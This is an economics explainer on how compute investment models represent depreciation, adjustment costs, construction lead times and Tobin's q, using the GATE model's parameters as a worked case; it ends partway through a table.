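# Adjustment costs and construction lead times in models of compute investment

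## What a compute investment model has to represent

Compute investment models describe how fast an economy can build up the hardware that trains and runs artificial intelligence. They usually sit inside larger growth models in which AI does some of the work that people now do. More hardware lets AI do more of that work, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more hardware. This loop is central to *GATE* (2025), a simulation from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The loop can run very fast on paper, but chip plants, power lines and lenders slow it in practice, and a modeller has to specify how.

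A compute investment model has to track the compute stock, meaning all AI computing hardware installed and usable at a given time. Modellers measure it in operations per year or in gigawatts of power drawn. Chips in a warehouse do not count. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the number running at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

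### Counting the stock

Next year's stock equals this year's stock, minus what depreciates, plus what builders add:

Q(next year) = Q(this year) − δ × Q(this year) + A

Here Q is the compute stock, δ is the share of it lost each year, and A is the hardware added during the year. A equals spending on hardware multiplied by the number of operations per year that a dollar buys. At about $30,000, an H100 provides roughly 10^18 operations per year per dollar, so a billion dollars buys about 10^27 operations per year, excluding the cost of buildings and cooling.

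Suppose the stock is 100 units, depreciation is 30 percent a year, and builders add 50 units during the year. The stock loses 30 units to depreciation and ends the year at 120. The gross expansion rate, which is additions divided by the existing stock, is 50 percent, but net growth is only 20 percent. If builders had added 30 units, the stock would have stayed at 100.

The gap between gross and net growth is always 30 percentage points at this rate of depreciation, but its importance depends on how fast the stock is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Growing that much from 100 units takes 190 units of additions if depreciation is 30 percent and 165 if it is 5 percent. Keeping the stock constant takes 30 units in the first case and 5 in the second. An error about depreciation therefore matters little in a simulated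 boom but a lot once the boom slows.

The GATE paper explains its 30 percent figure as a mixture of physical wear and obsolescence, and cites Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020), who studied chip failures on the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge. A constant loss of 30 percent a year leaves 34 percent of a batch after three years and 12 percent after six. Chips seem to last longer than that. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that over 95 percent of the processors in the best-cooled section of Titan survived three years, a loss of less than 2 percent a year. After six years, survival in that section ranged from over 60 percent to above 90 percent, depending on how close a chip sat to the cold air.

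So obsolescence must make up most of the 30 percent, but it is odd to subtract obsolescence from a stock counted in operations per year, because an old chip that still runs still delivers its operations. A working chip leaves the stock only when its owner switches it off, and owners have a reason to do that when another input, such as electricity, is scarce. In Goedecke's example, Nvidia's B100 supposedly draws twice the power of the older A100 and does five times the work. An operator short of electricity gains by replacing working A100s with B100s, because the same power then yields 2.5 times the computing, while an operator with power to spare would keep both.

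*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, is more pessimistic, arguing that competition makes three-year-old chips economically obsolete even if they still work. That may well be true of what the chips earn, but 30 percent looks high as a measure of lost computing capacity unless power is scarce, so the simulation is worth running at 5 or 10 percent as well.

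### The model without frictions

The simplest theory of investment has nothing in it to slow a firm down. The firm compares what one more unit of capital would earn with what the unit costs to hold for a year, and buys until the two are equal. This holding cost, which economists call the user cost, is roughly interest plus depreciation. At 10 percent interest and 30 percent depreciation, a dollar of hardware has to earn 40 cents a year. Dale Jorgenson built the theory in 1963. In the form that Caballero gives in *Aggregate Investment* (1999), the desired stock of capital is

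K* = aY / c

where Y is output, a is the share of output that goes to capital, and c is the user cost. If buyers suddenly expect AI services to be worth twice as much, aY doubles and K* doubles with it.

The formula gives a level of capital but not how fast a firm reaches it. When a firm can adjust instantly and at no cost, its choice of capital is what Abel and Eberly call "essentially a static decision", and its actual stock always equals the desired one. If the desired stock jumps from 100 units to 200, closing the gap over a year takes 100 extra units plus about 30 replacements. Closing it in a month requires adding hardware at a yearly rate of 1,230 units, and closing it in a day requires about 36,500. The rate grows without limit as the interval approaches zero.

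Krogh (2013), in *Investment*, traces this objection to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo and adds a warning. In a model with yearly steps, the infinite investment shows up as a single year of very large but finite investment, which Krogh calls camouflage. A modeller could easily mistake that year's figure for a forecast.

In reality, chip plants and data centres take a long time to complete. A chip plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to the estimate that GATE uses. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses US project records going back to 2003 and finds that a typical data centre project takes about a year to get from plan to the start of construction, and that developers abandon about a third of plans.

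Rental prices also suggest that frictions hold back investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimated that an AI data centre pays back its cost in about one year at the on-demand rental prices of late 2025. A dollar of hardware was therefore earning roughly a dollar a year, compared with the 40 cents needed to justify the investment. Without frictions, firms would invest until that gap closed. With output held fixed, Jorgenson's formula implies that the capital stock would immediately rise to 2.5 times its actual size.

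That number is rough because the payback estimate has a considerable margin of error, on-demand rental is an expensive way to rent a chip, and falling hardware prices raise the return an investment actually needs. Still, Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a supply that adjusts immediately.

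### Three ways to slow expansion down

A modeller can make speed expensive, make hardware arrive late, or limit how much arrives.

An adjustment cost is the extra cost of installing capital quickly, beyond its purchase price. The usual version is convex, meaning that it rises more than proportionally with the speed of installation. The lecture handout *Investment Notes* gives the example of a college dormitory, which costs more to build in six months than over a year. In *Fixed capital investment and Tobin's q*, Groth (2017) states more exactly that finishing the same project in half the time more than doubles the installation cost. A firm facing convex costs spreads the work out, but not indefinitely, because it loses the earnings of the missing capital every month it waits.

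Economists use "time to build" to mean that investment becomes productive only after a set lead time. A capacity ceiling limits how much builders can add in a period, whatever they are willing to pay. Haavelmo's own remedy for infinite investment resembled a ceiling. In his model, as Krogh describes it, investors face rationing in booms and invest nothing in recessions.

The table shows how a stock of 100 units changes after the desired level jumps to 200 and stays there. Under the rising cost, firms close a third of the remaining gap each year, a rate Groth quotes from a 1979 study by Clark. The delay is two years, about the time it takes to build a chip plant. The ceiling limits net growth to 25 units a year.

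| Years after the jump | Rising cost | Two-year delay | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 133 | 100 | 125 |
| 2 | 156 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 170 | 200 | 175 |
| 4 | 180 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 187 | 200 | 200 |

When adjustment costs rise with the pace of investment, the compute stock climbs gradually towards its target, fastest at the start, when the gap is widest. With a construction delay, the stock stays flat while earlier orders replace whatever fails, then makes the whole jump at once. With a ceiling on the pace of investment, the stock rises in a straight line.

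Depreciation turns that straight line into a curve, because a real factory's capacity limits gross additions, and a replacement chip uses as much capacity as an extra one. Suppose the plants can make 55 units a year and depreciation is 30 percent. In the first year, 30 units replace losses and 25 add to the stock. But losses grow with the stock, so it rises from 100 to 125, 143, 155 and 163, then levels off near 183, where depreciation equals the plants' entire output, and never reaches 200.

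The frictions also differ in how they respond to a bigger surprise, which probably matters more for forecasting than the shape of the curve. Suppose the desired stock jumps to 300 instead of 200. Under the rising cost, the first year ends at 167 units instead of 133, because firms are willing to pay for more speed. Under the delay, nothing changes for two years, and then the stock jumps to 300. Under the ceiling, the first four years look the same as before, and the extra demand raises the price of the scarce units. Two models can therefore match the same history of growth and still give very different forecasts once AI makes compute far more valuable than it has ever been.

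Real projects mix the three. A chip plant under construction is a delay for the company that ordered it, and for everyone else it means a ceiling on output until it opens. Similarly, Brandsaas and colleagues found that existing plans largely fix data centre investment for about a year ahead, after which it depends mainly on new plans. Their forecasts for 2027, made in late 2025, ranged from $360 billion to $930 billion a year depending only on how many new plans they assumed.

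Delay also costs money. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares ways of supplying US sites with electricity, and it adds the value of the computing lost while a site waits to the cost of each slower option. If hardware earns back its price in a year, a lost month is worth a twelfth of that price, or about 8 percent. A builder would pay almost that much for overtime or more expensive equipment to open a month sooner. An adjustment cost represents this kind of spending, so a modeller who includes both a delay and an adjustment cost has to avoid counting the same expense twice.

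### Physical limits and financial limits

Any of these frictions could represent physical and organisational limits or financial ones. The physical and organisational limits include the number of chip factories and the supply of electrical transformers, grid connections, skilled crews and permits. The financial limits are the cash firms earn, the amount lenders will advance, and investors' caution about committing money to hardware that might not pay for itself.

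The standard theory of adjustment costs leaves finance out. Groth's chapter starts from the Modigliani–Miller theorem, which implies that a firm's mix of debt and equity doesn't affect what it builds, though Groth concedes that the theorem's conditions are "quite idealized". The theory fits the data poorly. In the US aggregate figures that Caballero reviews, investment closely tracks cash flow and sales growth but correlates only weakly with the cost of capital and with Tobin's q, the market value of firms' capital divided by the cost of replacing it.

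Strong sales raise both a firm's cash flow and the capital stock it wants, so a correlation between cash flow and investment is weak evidence by itself that cash shortages hold investment back. Firms with plenty of cash can also be cautious. Caballero stresses that most investment is sunk, meaning that the owner cannot get the money back out, and that firms with poor information about the future will often wait.

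Financing has become hard to leave out of models of investment in AI hardware. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Once it does, the companies have to fund further growth in spending from reserves, borrowing or new shares.

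A model has to represent financial and physical limits separately because different events loosen them. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a fixed budget buys about 30 percent more compute each year. A fixed amount of power supports more compute only if chips do more work per watt, and better chips do not increase the supply of electricians. Rising AI revenue can relieve a cash shortage within a few quarters, but a project waiting for a grid connection may wait just as long as before. A modeller cannot tell from high rental prices which limit is binding, because compute is scarce in both cases.

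A compute investment model has to represent which limit holds growth back, and by how much. Suppose that in some year chip plants can supply 60 units of compute, the grid can connect 45, and firms can finance 80. The stock gains 45 units before depreciation. The grid is the binding limit, and it holds growth 15 units below what chip supply would allow. Doubling the finance or building a new chip plant would add nothing.

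## Choosing an adjustment cost function and deriving Tobin's q

Most investment models that make speed expensive use a quadratic cost. If a firm owns K units of capital, pays a price of 1 for each new unit and adds I units in a year, its total spending is

I + aI²/(2K)

The first term is the purchase price and the second is the adjustment cost. The constant a determines how expensive it is to invest quickly. With a = 2 and a stock of 100 units, the adjustment cost is 1 for adding 10 units, 4 for adding 20, and 16 for adding 40.

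### From the cost to an investment rule

Marginal q is the value of one more installed unit of capital divided by its purchase price. Buying I units gives the firm capital worth qI, and the firm picks I to make qI minus its total spending as large as possible. One more unit of investment raises spending by 1 + a(I/K), so the firm expands until

q = 1 + a(I/K)

which rearranges to

I/K = (q − 1)/a

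The left-hand side is the gross expansion rate. If a = 2 and q = 1.6, it is 30 percent a year. A firm with 100 units then buys 30 more, pays 30 for them plus 9 in adjustment costs, and gets new capital worth 48. The last unit costs 1.60, which is what it is worth, but the average unit costs 1.30, so the firm gains 9 overall.

At 30 percent depreciation, that firm is not growing. Replacement hardware also incurs the adjustment cost, so a constant stock requires q = 1 + aδ, which is 1.6 here. A q above 1 therefore does not always mean that the firm is growing. Some models apply the cost only to investment beyond replacement, so their steady-state q is 1.

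The constant a is a length of time, measured in years because the expansion rate is per year and q has no units. It is how long a firm with a q of 2 would take to buy as much capital as it already owns. At a = 2 and a q of 1.6, the same purchase takes 3.3 years. A model with quarterly steps needs a = 8 to represent the same cost, and leaving a at 2 would make the adjustment cost a quarter of what it should be.

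The time a firm takes to reach its desired stock is a different quantity, because q falls as the stock grows. Near the steady state, the gap closes at a rate λ that solves

λ² + rλ = (1 − α)M/a

where r is the interest rate, α is capital's share of output and M is what one more unit of capital earns in a year. (This assumes a standard Cobb–Douglas production function with the other inputs fixed.) With 10 percent interest, 30 percent depreciation and a capital share of one third, M is about 0.55 when a = 2, and the firm closes about 32 percent of the gap in a year. That is close to the one third that Clark estimated in 1979. With a = 0.5 it closes about half the gap in a year, and with a = 10 about a fifth.

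### What goes into q

q is the discounted value of everything the extra unit will earn. If a unit earns a constant m a year while it lasts, and we ignore the small saving it brings on later installation, q = m/(r + δ). If the rental prices of late 2025 lasted, m would be about 1. At 10 percent interest and 30 percent depreciation, q would then be 2.5, and with a = 2 the firm would expand by 75 percent a year. If rents instead fell by a further 20 percent a year as better chips arrived, q would be 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the firm would expand by 33 percent, barely more than replacement. So today's rental price tells a modeller little about investment without a forecast of later ones.

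Dividing the cost by K also changes the effect of β. Groth's *Fixed capital investment and Tobin's q* analyzes a cost of (β/2)I², which leaves K out. If wages and interest rates are constant, the firm in that model invests the same gross amount every year, and its capital stock approaches the desired level at the rate of depreciation. Raising β lowers the desired level but doesn't change how fast the firm approaches it, so β can't be calibrated to slow a boom.

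With K in the denominator, an industry ten times as large can add ten times as much hardware at the same cost per unit. Groth justifies this by arguing that a big plant can keep working while it installs a machine, and that experienced firms make fewer mistakes. This is reasonable for data centre operators and their crews, but less so for chip plants and transformer factories, whose capacity doesn't grow just because more data centres exist. A scaled cost can't stop exponential growth on its own, because if q stays at 3, the hardware stock keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

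The recent boom is hard to reconcile with a = 2. In a model with yearly steps, the recent 2.6-fold growth in capacity (an expansion rate of 190 percent at 30 percent depreciation) requires a q of 4.8 and adjustment costs of $1.90 per dollar of hardware. In continuous time, the expansion rate is about 126 percent because the stock grows during the year, and the figures fall to 3.5 and $1.26. Both cost figures are too high to be believable as spending on overtime and rushed deliveries. With a = 0.5, the continuous version gives a q of 1.6 and adjustment costs of 31 cents per dollar, which could at least be true. At these growth rates, the length of the time step affects the results nearly as much as the economic assumptions do.

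### When a firm's market value reveals q

Nobody observes marginal q, but investors can observe Tobin's q, also called average q, which uses the market value of a firm's shares plus its debt. In *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q* (1981; journal version 1982), Hayashi worked out when the two are equal. The firm must take prices as given, and both production and adjustment costs must have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the result. The quadratic cost above has constant returns to scale because doubling I and K doubles aI²/(2K).

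Under these conditions, a firm with twice the capital of another can do everything the smaller firm does at double the scale, so it is worth twice as much. Value is therefore proportional to capital, and the last unit of capital is worth the same as the average unit. If returns diminish, the last unit is worth less than the average, and average q overstates the incentive to invest.

AI firms fairly clearly fail the price-taking condition. Suppose a firm has hardware that would cost $100 billion to replace, a marginal q of 1.2, and expected monopoly profits with a present value of $80 billion. Its market value is then $200 billion, so its average q is 2. With a = 2, a model that uses average q predicts 50 percent expansion instead of the correct 10 percent. Groth notes that the theorem still holds for monopolists whose cash flow doubles when they double capital, labour and investment. But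 a firm whose prices fall as it sells more would need increasing returns in production to meet that condition.

Scarce sites cause a similar problem. A company that secured cheap power and a grid connection years ago earns a rent on them that is included in its share price, but it can't get another site on the same terms. *Tobin's q, Economic Rents, and the Optimal Stock of Capital*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses rents of this kind to explain why measured q and the demand for capital often diverge.

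Intangible assets also inflate average q, but they do so by being left out of the denominator. A firm worth $240 billion that owns $100 billion of servers and $100 billion of software, trained models and organisational know-how has a q of 1.2 on all its capital but 2.4 on the servers alone. Hall (2000), in *The Stock Market and Capital Accumulation*, used this relationship to measure intangible capital. Hall assumed that firms earn no lasting monopoly profits, took the market value of US corporations as given, and used an adjustment cost function to split that value into a price and a quantity of capital. Hall found large amounts of intangible capital, especially in the 1990s, that no company accounts or government statistics recorded. However, the method depends on share prices being fair, and Hall's data end in 1999, near the top of a stock market boom. A high valuation alone also can't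 distinguish intangible capital from monopoly power, and the two have different implications for how much hardware a firm will buy.

Most of the big buyers of compute also run other businesses. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in 2022 at $155 billion, and note that it also paid for warehouses, logistics and offices. Measuring a single q across all of a firm's businesses can hide a boom in compute or exaggerate it. If compute is a quarter of a firm's capital and the q of compute doubles from 1.5 to 3, while everything else stays at 1.5, the firm's average q rises only to about 1.9. CoreWeave and similar companies, which own data centres and sell little except computing, would give a clearer measure of q for compute. But Wachter and Wachter put the 2025 capital spending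 of four such firms plus xAI at about $38 billion, a tenth of what the big five spent.

For a compute model, it is probably better to calculate q inside the simulation from the expected earnings of hardware and to use share prices only as a rough check.

### Other shapes for the cost

If the adjustment cost rises with a power of the expansion rate greater than two, very fast expansion becomes much more expensive. When the marginal adjustment cost is b(I/K)ⁿ, the investment rule is I/K = ((q − 1)/b)^(1/n), and n = 1 gives the quadratic case. The table shows four rules, all set so that a q of 1.6 gives 30 percent expansion. The last column uses I/K = ψ ln q, which appears in recent work on AI valuations.

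| q | Quadratic cost (n = 1) | Cubic cost (n = 2) | Fourth-power cost (n = 3) | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2.2 | 60% | 42% | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 55% | 45% | 70% |
| 5 | 200% | 77% | 56% | 103% |

We can't distinguish these rules using data from ordinary years, when q stays near its value in the first row, but at a q of 5 they differ by a factor of more than three. As the power rises, the rule approaches a fixed ceiling on investment. Higher powers suit a sector whose suppliers can expand output somewhat before reaching capacity, and GATE uses a function steeper than the quadratic for this reason.

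Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (2005) made the cost depend on the change in investment instead, in a model meant to match the gradual response of investment to monetary policy. A firm that invests I this year after investing J last year loses a share of I that depends on I/J. Suppose the share is (b/2)(I/J − 1)² with b = 0.5, and a firm with 100 units of capital that has been adding 30 a year decides to add 60. It loses a quarter of the 60, or 15, in the first year. If it invests 60 again the next year, it loses nothing. Under the ordinary quadratic cost with a = 2 and 30 percent depreciation, the same firm would lose 36 in the first year and about 28 in the second.

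A cost on changes in investment fits one feature of the AI boom that the ordinary quadratic cost misses, which is that investment accelerates. The big five's capital spending rose from $226 billion in 2024 to $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026 and an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. Wachter and Wachter point out that under a quadratic cost, investment jumps after a single piece of good news and then slows down, whereas in the data it speeds up. With a cost on changes, investment starts slowly and then accelerates. Such a cost is also plausible for compute, where the hard part may be expanding crews, suppliers and management, so that a company that installed ten gigawatts last year can install ten more without much strain.

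One drawback of the formula above is that investment no longer depends on q alone, so the simulation has to carry last year's investment as an extra variable. The modeller must also decide how much growth incurs no adjustment cost, because under this formula a sector that doubles every year incurs the cost every year. The formula also penalises cuts as heavily as increases, so companies in the model would keep buying chips for a while after a crash, whereas real companies could probably cancel orders much faster than they built them up.

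Fixed costs are the third alternative. Designing a site, getting permits and building a substation cost about the same whether the firm fills half the building or all of it. Suppose each expansion has a fixed cost of 5, the firm's desired stock grows by 10 units a year, and each missing unit costs it 0.2 a year in lost profit. The cheapest policy is to build about 22 units at once, roughly every 2.2 years.

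Under fixed costs, q no longer determines investment. A firm about to build values one more unit of capital at its purchase price, because it could then buy one fewer in the next batch. A firm that has just built also values one more unit at its purchase price, because it chose the batch size so that the last unit was worth exactly that. So q is 1 both when investment is large and when it is zero. In between, the firm is short of capital and q is above 1, but the firm does not invest. The working paper *Fixed Costs: The Demise of Marginal q* proves more generally that the correlation between investment and marginal q can have either sign. Average q can still predict investment under some conditions, but profits and sales then predict it just as well.

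*On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs* (Cooper and Haltiwanger 2000, journal version 2006) estimates which mix of costs best reproduces how investment responds to profitability in individual US plants. The best fit combined convex costs, fixed costs and irreversibility, meaning that a plant can't sell capital for what it paid. A model of one company or one region with a handful of giant campuses should include fixed costs. In a model of world compute, hundreds of projects start at different times and the lumps in investment mostly average out, so a smooth cost is adequate. Irreversibility doesn't average out in a slump, because every firm wants to sell at once.

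### The empirical record

If the quadratic theory is right, a regression of I/K on q should have a slope of 1/a. The results have disappointed economists for decades, and the Boston Fed paper calls the link between the demand for capital and measured q often "tenuous" and at times "perverse". A small slope also implies implausibly large adjustment costs. If the slope is 0.05, for instance, a is 20 years, and a firm that invests only to replace 30 percent of its capital each year would pay three dollars in adjustment costs for every dollar of equipment.

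Direct estimates of *a* are much smaller. Shapiro (1986), in *The Dynamic Demand for Capital and Labor*, estimated the conditions that a profit-maximising firm's choices must satisfy from one period to the next, without using share prices, and found that capital adjusts rapidly. Hall (2004), in *Measuring Factor Adjustment Costs*, applied the same general approach to annual data for broad US industries. He found fairly strong evidence against substantial adjustment costs for either labour or capital, and concluded that these costs explain little of the large swings in corporate value relative to the cost of capital. If *a* is small, competition quickly brings a high q back down, and a valuation that stays high for years must reflect monopoly profits, intangibles or a mistake by investors.

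Defenders of q blame the measurement. Random error in q biases the slope towards zero. If half the variation in measured q is noise, the slope halves and the implied a doubles. Noise can't explain the whole problem, since reducing the implied a from 20 years to 2 would require nine tenths of the variation to be noise. Omitted intangibles also weaken the link between q and investment. When a company's software becomes more valuable, measured q rises, but the company may have no reason to buy more equipment. Fixed costs would weaken the link further.

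I find the direct estimates more credible than the regressions, but neither transfers easily to compute. Both come from industries that rarely expand by more than a small fraction in a year, so they are useful for the top of the table above but provide almost no evidence about the bottom. They also measure costs inside the firm or industry. When every AI company buys chips and transformers at once, suppliers charge more, and a single firm's accounts record the increase as part of an ordinary purchase price. A model of the whole sector needs to include that increase as well. A value of a around 0.5 seems a sensible start for the internal costs, with 2 as a high case.

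### High valuations as a cause of investment

Some models use q as more than a gauge of profitability. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, optimism about AI raises share prices, the higher q makes investment profitable, and the resulting capital can end up justifying the optimism. The stock of capital grows at the rate

ψ ln q − δ

Near q = 1, this is almost the quadratic rule with a = 1/ψ. Caballero's numerical example uses ψ = 3, which is equivalent to an a of about four months, and depreciation of 5 percent. With these values, q only has to be 1.017 to keep the stock constant.

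Two features of AI keep the boom going. AI capital does work that people used to do, so adding more of it is like adding workers, and the return on capital stays flat over a long stretch instead of falling. Income also shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it, and the extra saving eventually lowers interest rates. Lower rates raise the present value of future profits, which supports the high share prices that started the process.

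The example economy can settle at a capital stock of 0.224 or at 0.792, about three and a half times as much, and q is 1.017 at both. For the economy to move from the lower stock to the higher one, q has to jump and stay above 1.017 on the way. This transition requires moderate adjustment costs, because valuations can hardly rise above replacement cost if adjustment costs are very low, and capital hardly responds to valuations if they are very high. If investors lose confidence partway, q drops, investment collapses and the economy returns to the smaller stock, even if the technology hasn't changed.

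Caballero presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim that current valuations fit it. The 5 percent depreciation rate is a weak assumption for compute. At 30 percent, capital has to earn at least 0.33 a year to cover its replacement, but in the example it earns 0.058 on the flat stretch. The larger stock can't be sustained unless AI capital becomes nearly six times as productive. Caballero warns that faster obsolescence can remove the high-capital outcome, and ordinary estimates of hardware depreciation are enough to remove it in this example.

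The crash also depends on the cost function. If q falls to 0.9, the rule implies that firms scrap capital so fast that the stock shrinks at 37 percent a year. Owners of working chips would more likely keep running them, so the stock would shrink at 5 percent a year. A modeller who borrows this rule for compute should keep gross investment from going below zero.

### Inferring expectations from capital spending

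Wachter and Wachter instead infer beliefs from investment, asking how much more productive AI firms must expect their capital to be to justify their spending plans. In their model, with no adjustment costs, the desired capital stock rises in proportion to productivity, so a firm that expects productivity to double wants twice the capital.

They start from the $155 billion of capital spending in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out capital, and capital depreciates by 25 percent a year, the initial stock was 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Spending over 2024–2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Let m be the factor by which productivity rises. Without frictions, firms make the whole jump in the first year and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three:

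2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m)

Dividing by 620 gives 3.95 = 1.75m − 0.75, so m is about 2.69 and the desired stock is $1,667 billion. Of the total spending, $1,047 billion pays for expansion and the other $1,405 billion for replacement.

The frictionless model matches total spending by construction but gets the timing badly wrong. It has firms spending about $1,200 billion in 2024 and $417 billion in each later year, while actual spending starts at $226 billion and climbs. Accumulating the actual figures year by year, with 25 percent depreciation, gives a stock of $2,162 billion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the initial one. Later spending has had less time to depreciate by then. Wachter and Wachter make the same correction in their slides and get a range of 3.4 to 5.0.

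Adjustment costs raise the estimate further, because firms that face them are still short of their target. The table shows what each year's spending implies under the quadratic rule with a = 2 and under partial adjustment, in which firms close a third of the gap to their target each year.

| Year | Spending ($bn) | Stock at start of year ($bn) | Spending ÷ stock | q if a = 2 | Desired stock under partial adjustment ($bn) |
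|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 620 | 36% | 1.7 | 833 |
| 2025 | 381 | 691 | 55% | 2.1 | 1,316 |
| 2026 | 755 | 899 | 84% | 2.7 | 2,490 |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 1,429 | 76% | 2.5 | 3,627 |

By 2027 the desired stock is 5.9 times the initial one, more than double the result without frictions. It also rises every year, which is hard to reconcile with a single productivity boom before 2024. Either firms kept revising their expectations upwards, or something other than a convex cost, such as construction time, delayed the early spending. Wachter and Wachter reject the quadratic cost because it implies slowing investment, and use partial adjustment instead from 2029 onwards, but investment also slows under partial adjustment after a single shock.

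Some effects work in the opposite direction. If recorded spending includes adjustment costs, part of the money bought no capital. With a = 2, spending equal to 84 percent of the capital stock then adds only 54 percent to it, and q in 2026 is 2.1 instead of 2.7. Firms that face adjustment costs also start investing early, so some of the spending may anticipate breakthroughs expected after 2027. Treating that spending as a response to a boom that has already happened overstates the boom.

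The starting stock matters about as much as the frictions. At 10 percent depreciation, the same $155 billion implies an initial stock of $1,550 billion, and the frictionless factor falls to 1.9. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half continued unchanged, the factor rises to 4.4. The factor also ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

All these numbers measure what managers appear to believe. Companies competing for the same customers may plan for market shares that add up to more than the whole market, in which case total spending would imply a larger productivity gain than any consistent forecast would support. Firms with monopoly power would hold back investment to keep prices up, so the same spending from them would imply a larger gain.

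## Setting the parameters: the GATE model as a worked case

A cost function steeper than the quadratic needs one number for the speed at which expansion starts to get expensive and another for how sharply the cost then rises. *GATE* gives defaults for both, with ranges and reasons, so a modeller can check them against the recent boom. At the speed of that boom, the defaults imply hardware costs far higher than anyone has paid. A modeller can use this comparison to reject the defaults but not to choose replacements, because prices are a poor guide to adjustment costs.

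### The cost function

Let g be the gross expansion rate, a the adjustment timescale in years, and χ (the Greek letter chi) an exponent that sets the steepness. In *GATE*, a year's spending on compute, divided by the cost of replacing the whole stock at the base price of hardware, is

((ag + 1)^χ − 1) / (χa)

Suppose replacing the stock would cost $100 billion, a is 2, χ is 4 and g is 50 percent. Then ag + 1 is 2, and 2⁴ − 1 is 15. Dividing 15 by χa, which is 8, gives 1.875. Firms spend $187.5 billion on hardware with a base price of $50 billion, so the average cost multiple is 3.75.

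With χ = 1 the formula reduces to g, and speed costs nothing extra. With χ = 2 it becomes

((ag + 1)² − 1) / (2a) = g + ag²/2

which is the ordinary quadratic cost. *GATE* uses that version, with a = 1, for conventional capital such as buildings and machinery. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of the last unit divided by its base price, is the slope of the formula:

(ag + 1)^(χ − 1)

Firms expand until marginal q equals this number, which gives the investment rule g = (q^(1/(χ − 1)) − 1)/a. In the example above, the last unit costs eight times its base price.

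When g is small, the marginal cost is close to 1 + (χ − 1)ag, so only the product (χ − 1)a matters. GATE's defaults, χ = 4 and a = 2, make that product 6 years. A slowly growing compute sector in GATE therefore behaves as if it had a quadratic adjustment cost with a parameter of 6, compared with the 0.5 to 2 that seemed reasonable for costs inside the firm.

At high speeds χ matters in its own right because it determines how strongly suppliers respond to price. When ag is well above 1, a 1 percent rise in the price of the last unit leads suppliers to provide about 1/(χ − 1) percent more hardware. This ratio is the elasticity of supply, and it approaches one third at χ = 4. A modeller could in principle measure it.

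### Where the defaults come from

*GATE* lets χ range from 3 to 5 and a from 1 to 4 years, and sets depreciation at 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's documentation for the online version gives the same defaults.

*GATE* makes a qualitative case for χ and cites no estimate of it from data. AI chips depend on an intricate supply chain that is hard to expand, so buyers probably have to pay large premiums to get hardware faster than suppliers can build new plants and lithography machines. *GATE* therefore assumes something "substantially steeper" for compute than the exponent of 2 it gives conventional capital, though it lists compute adjustment costs among its highly uncertain inputs. For conventional capital, it does cite an empirical estimate, by Charlotta Groth (a different economist from the author of the chapter on Tobin's q), who put *a* at roughly 1 to 3 years using UK data for 1970–2000.

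The default a of 2 years comes from a survey of how long chip plants take to build, but the meaning of a depends on χ. *GATE* describes the timescale for conventional capital as roughly the period over which the stock could double without serious adjustment costs. Under a quadratic cost, firms expanding at that pace pay 1.5 times the base price on average. With χ = 4 they pay 3.75 times the base price, which is surely a serious adjustment cost. A modeller using χ = 4 would need an a of about 0.52 for the last unit to cost twice its base price when the stock doubles over two years, as it would under the quadratic with the default a.

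The depreciation rate has a firmer basis, but the calculation is loose. *GATE* sets the yearly failure rate to the reciprocal of the Titan processors' average life of 2.8 years. That reciprocal is 36 percent, but the paper gives it as approximately 30 percent. It also notes that replacement processors installed in 2017 lasted much longer than the ones that had failed.

*GATE*'s explanation of a contains a mistake that could mislead anyone setting the parameter by hand. According to the paper, if a is 1 year, costs are quadratic and firms invest 100 percent of the stock's value in a year, they lose around 70 percent of the money to adjustment costs. Setting g + g²/2 equal to 1 gives g = √3 − 1, or 0.73, so about 73 percent of the money becomes hardware and 27 percent is lost. The 70 percent was presumably meant to be the share that survives. With quadratic costs, a would have to be nearly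 16 years for firms to lose 70 percent. The figure is close to correct for GATE's actual compute settings, under which the same spending loses 63 percent.

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub asked for a better explanation of the functional forms. He accepted most of them as standard but thought many readers would need to know why those particular formulas were chosen, "especially" the one for capital adjustment costs. His comment is about the macroeconomic part of the model, where the quadratic has at least been used for decades. The need for an explanation is greater for compute, where the exponent is a guess. Golub also called some of the adjustment cost assumptions controversial, but said that writing down a formula is valuable because it gives people something to argue about.

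### What the defaults imply

The table shows costs at GATE's defaults, with a mild quadratic cost for comparison. An expansion rate of 30 percent just replaces worn-out hardware.

| Gross expansion rate | Average multiple (χ = 4, a = 2) | Marginal multiple (χ = 4, a = 2) | Average multiple (χ = 2, a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.08 |
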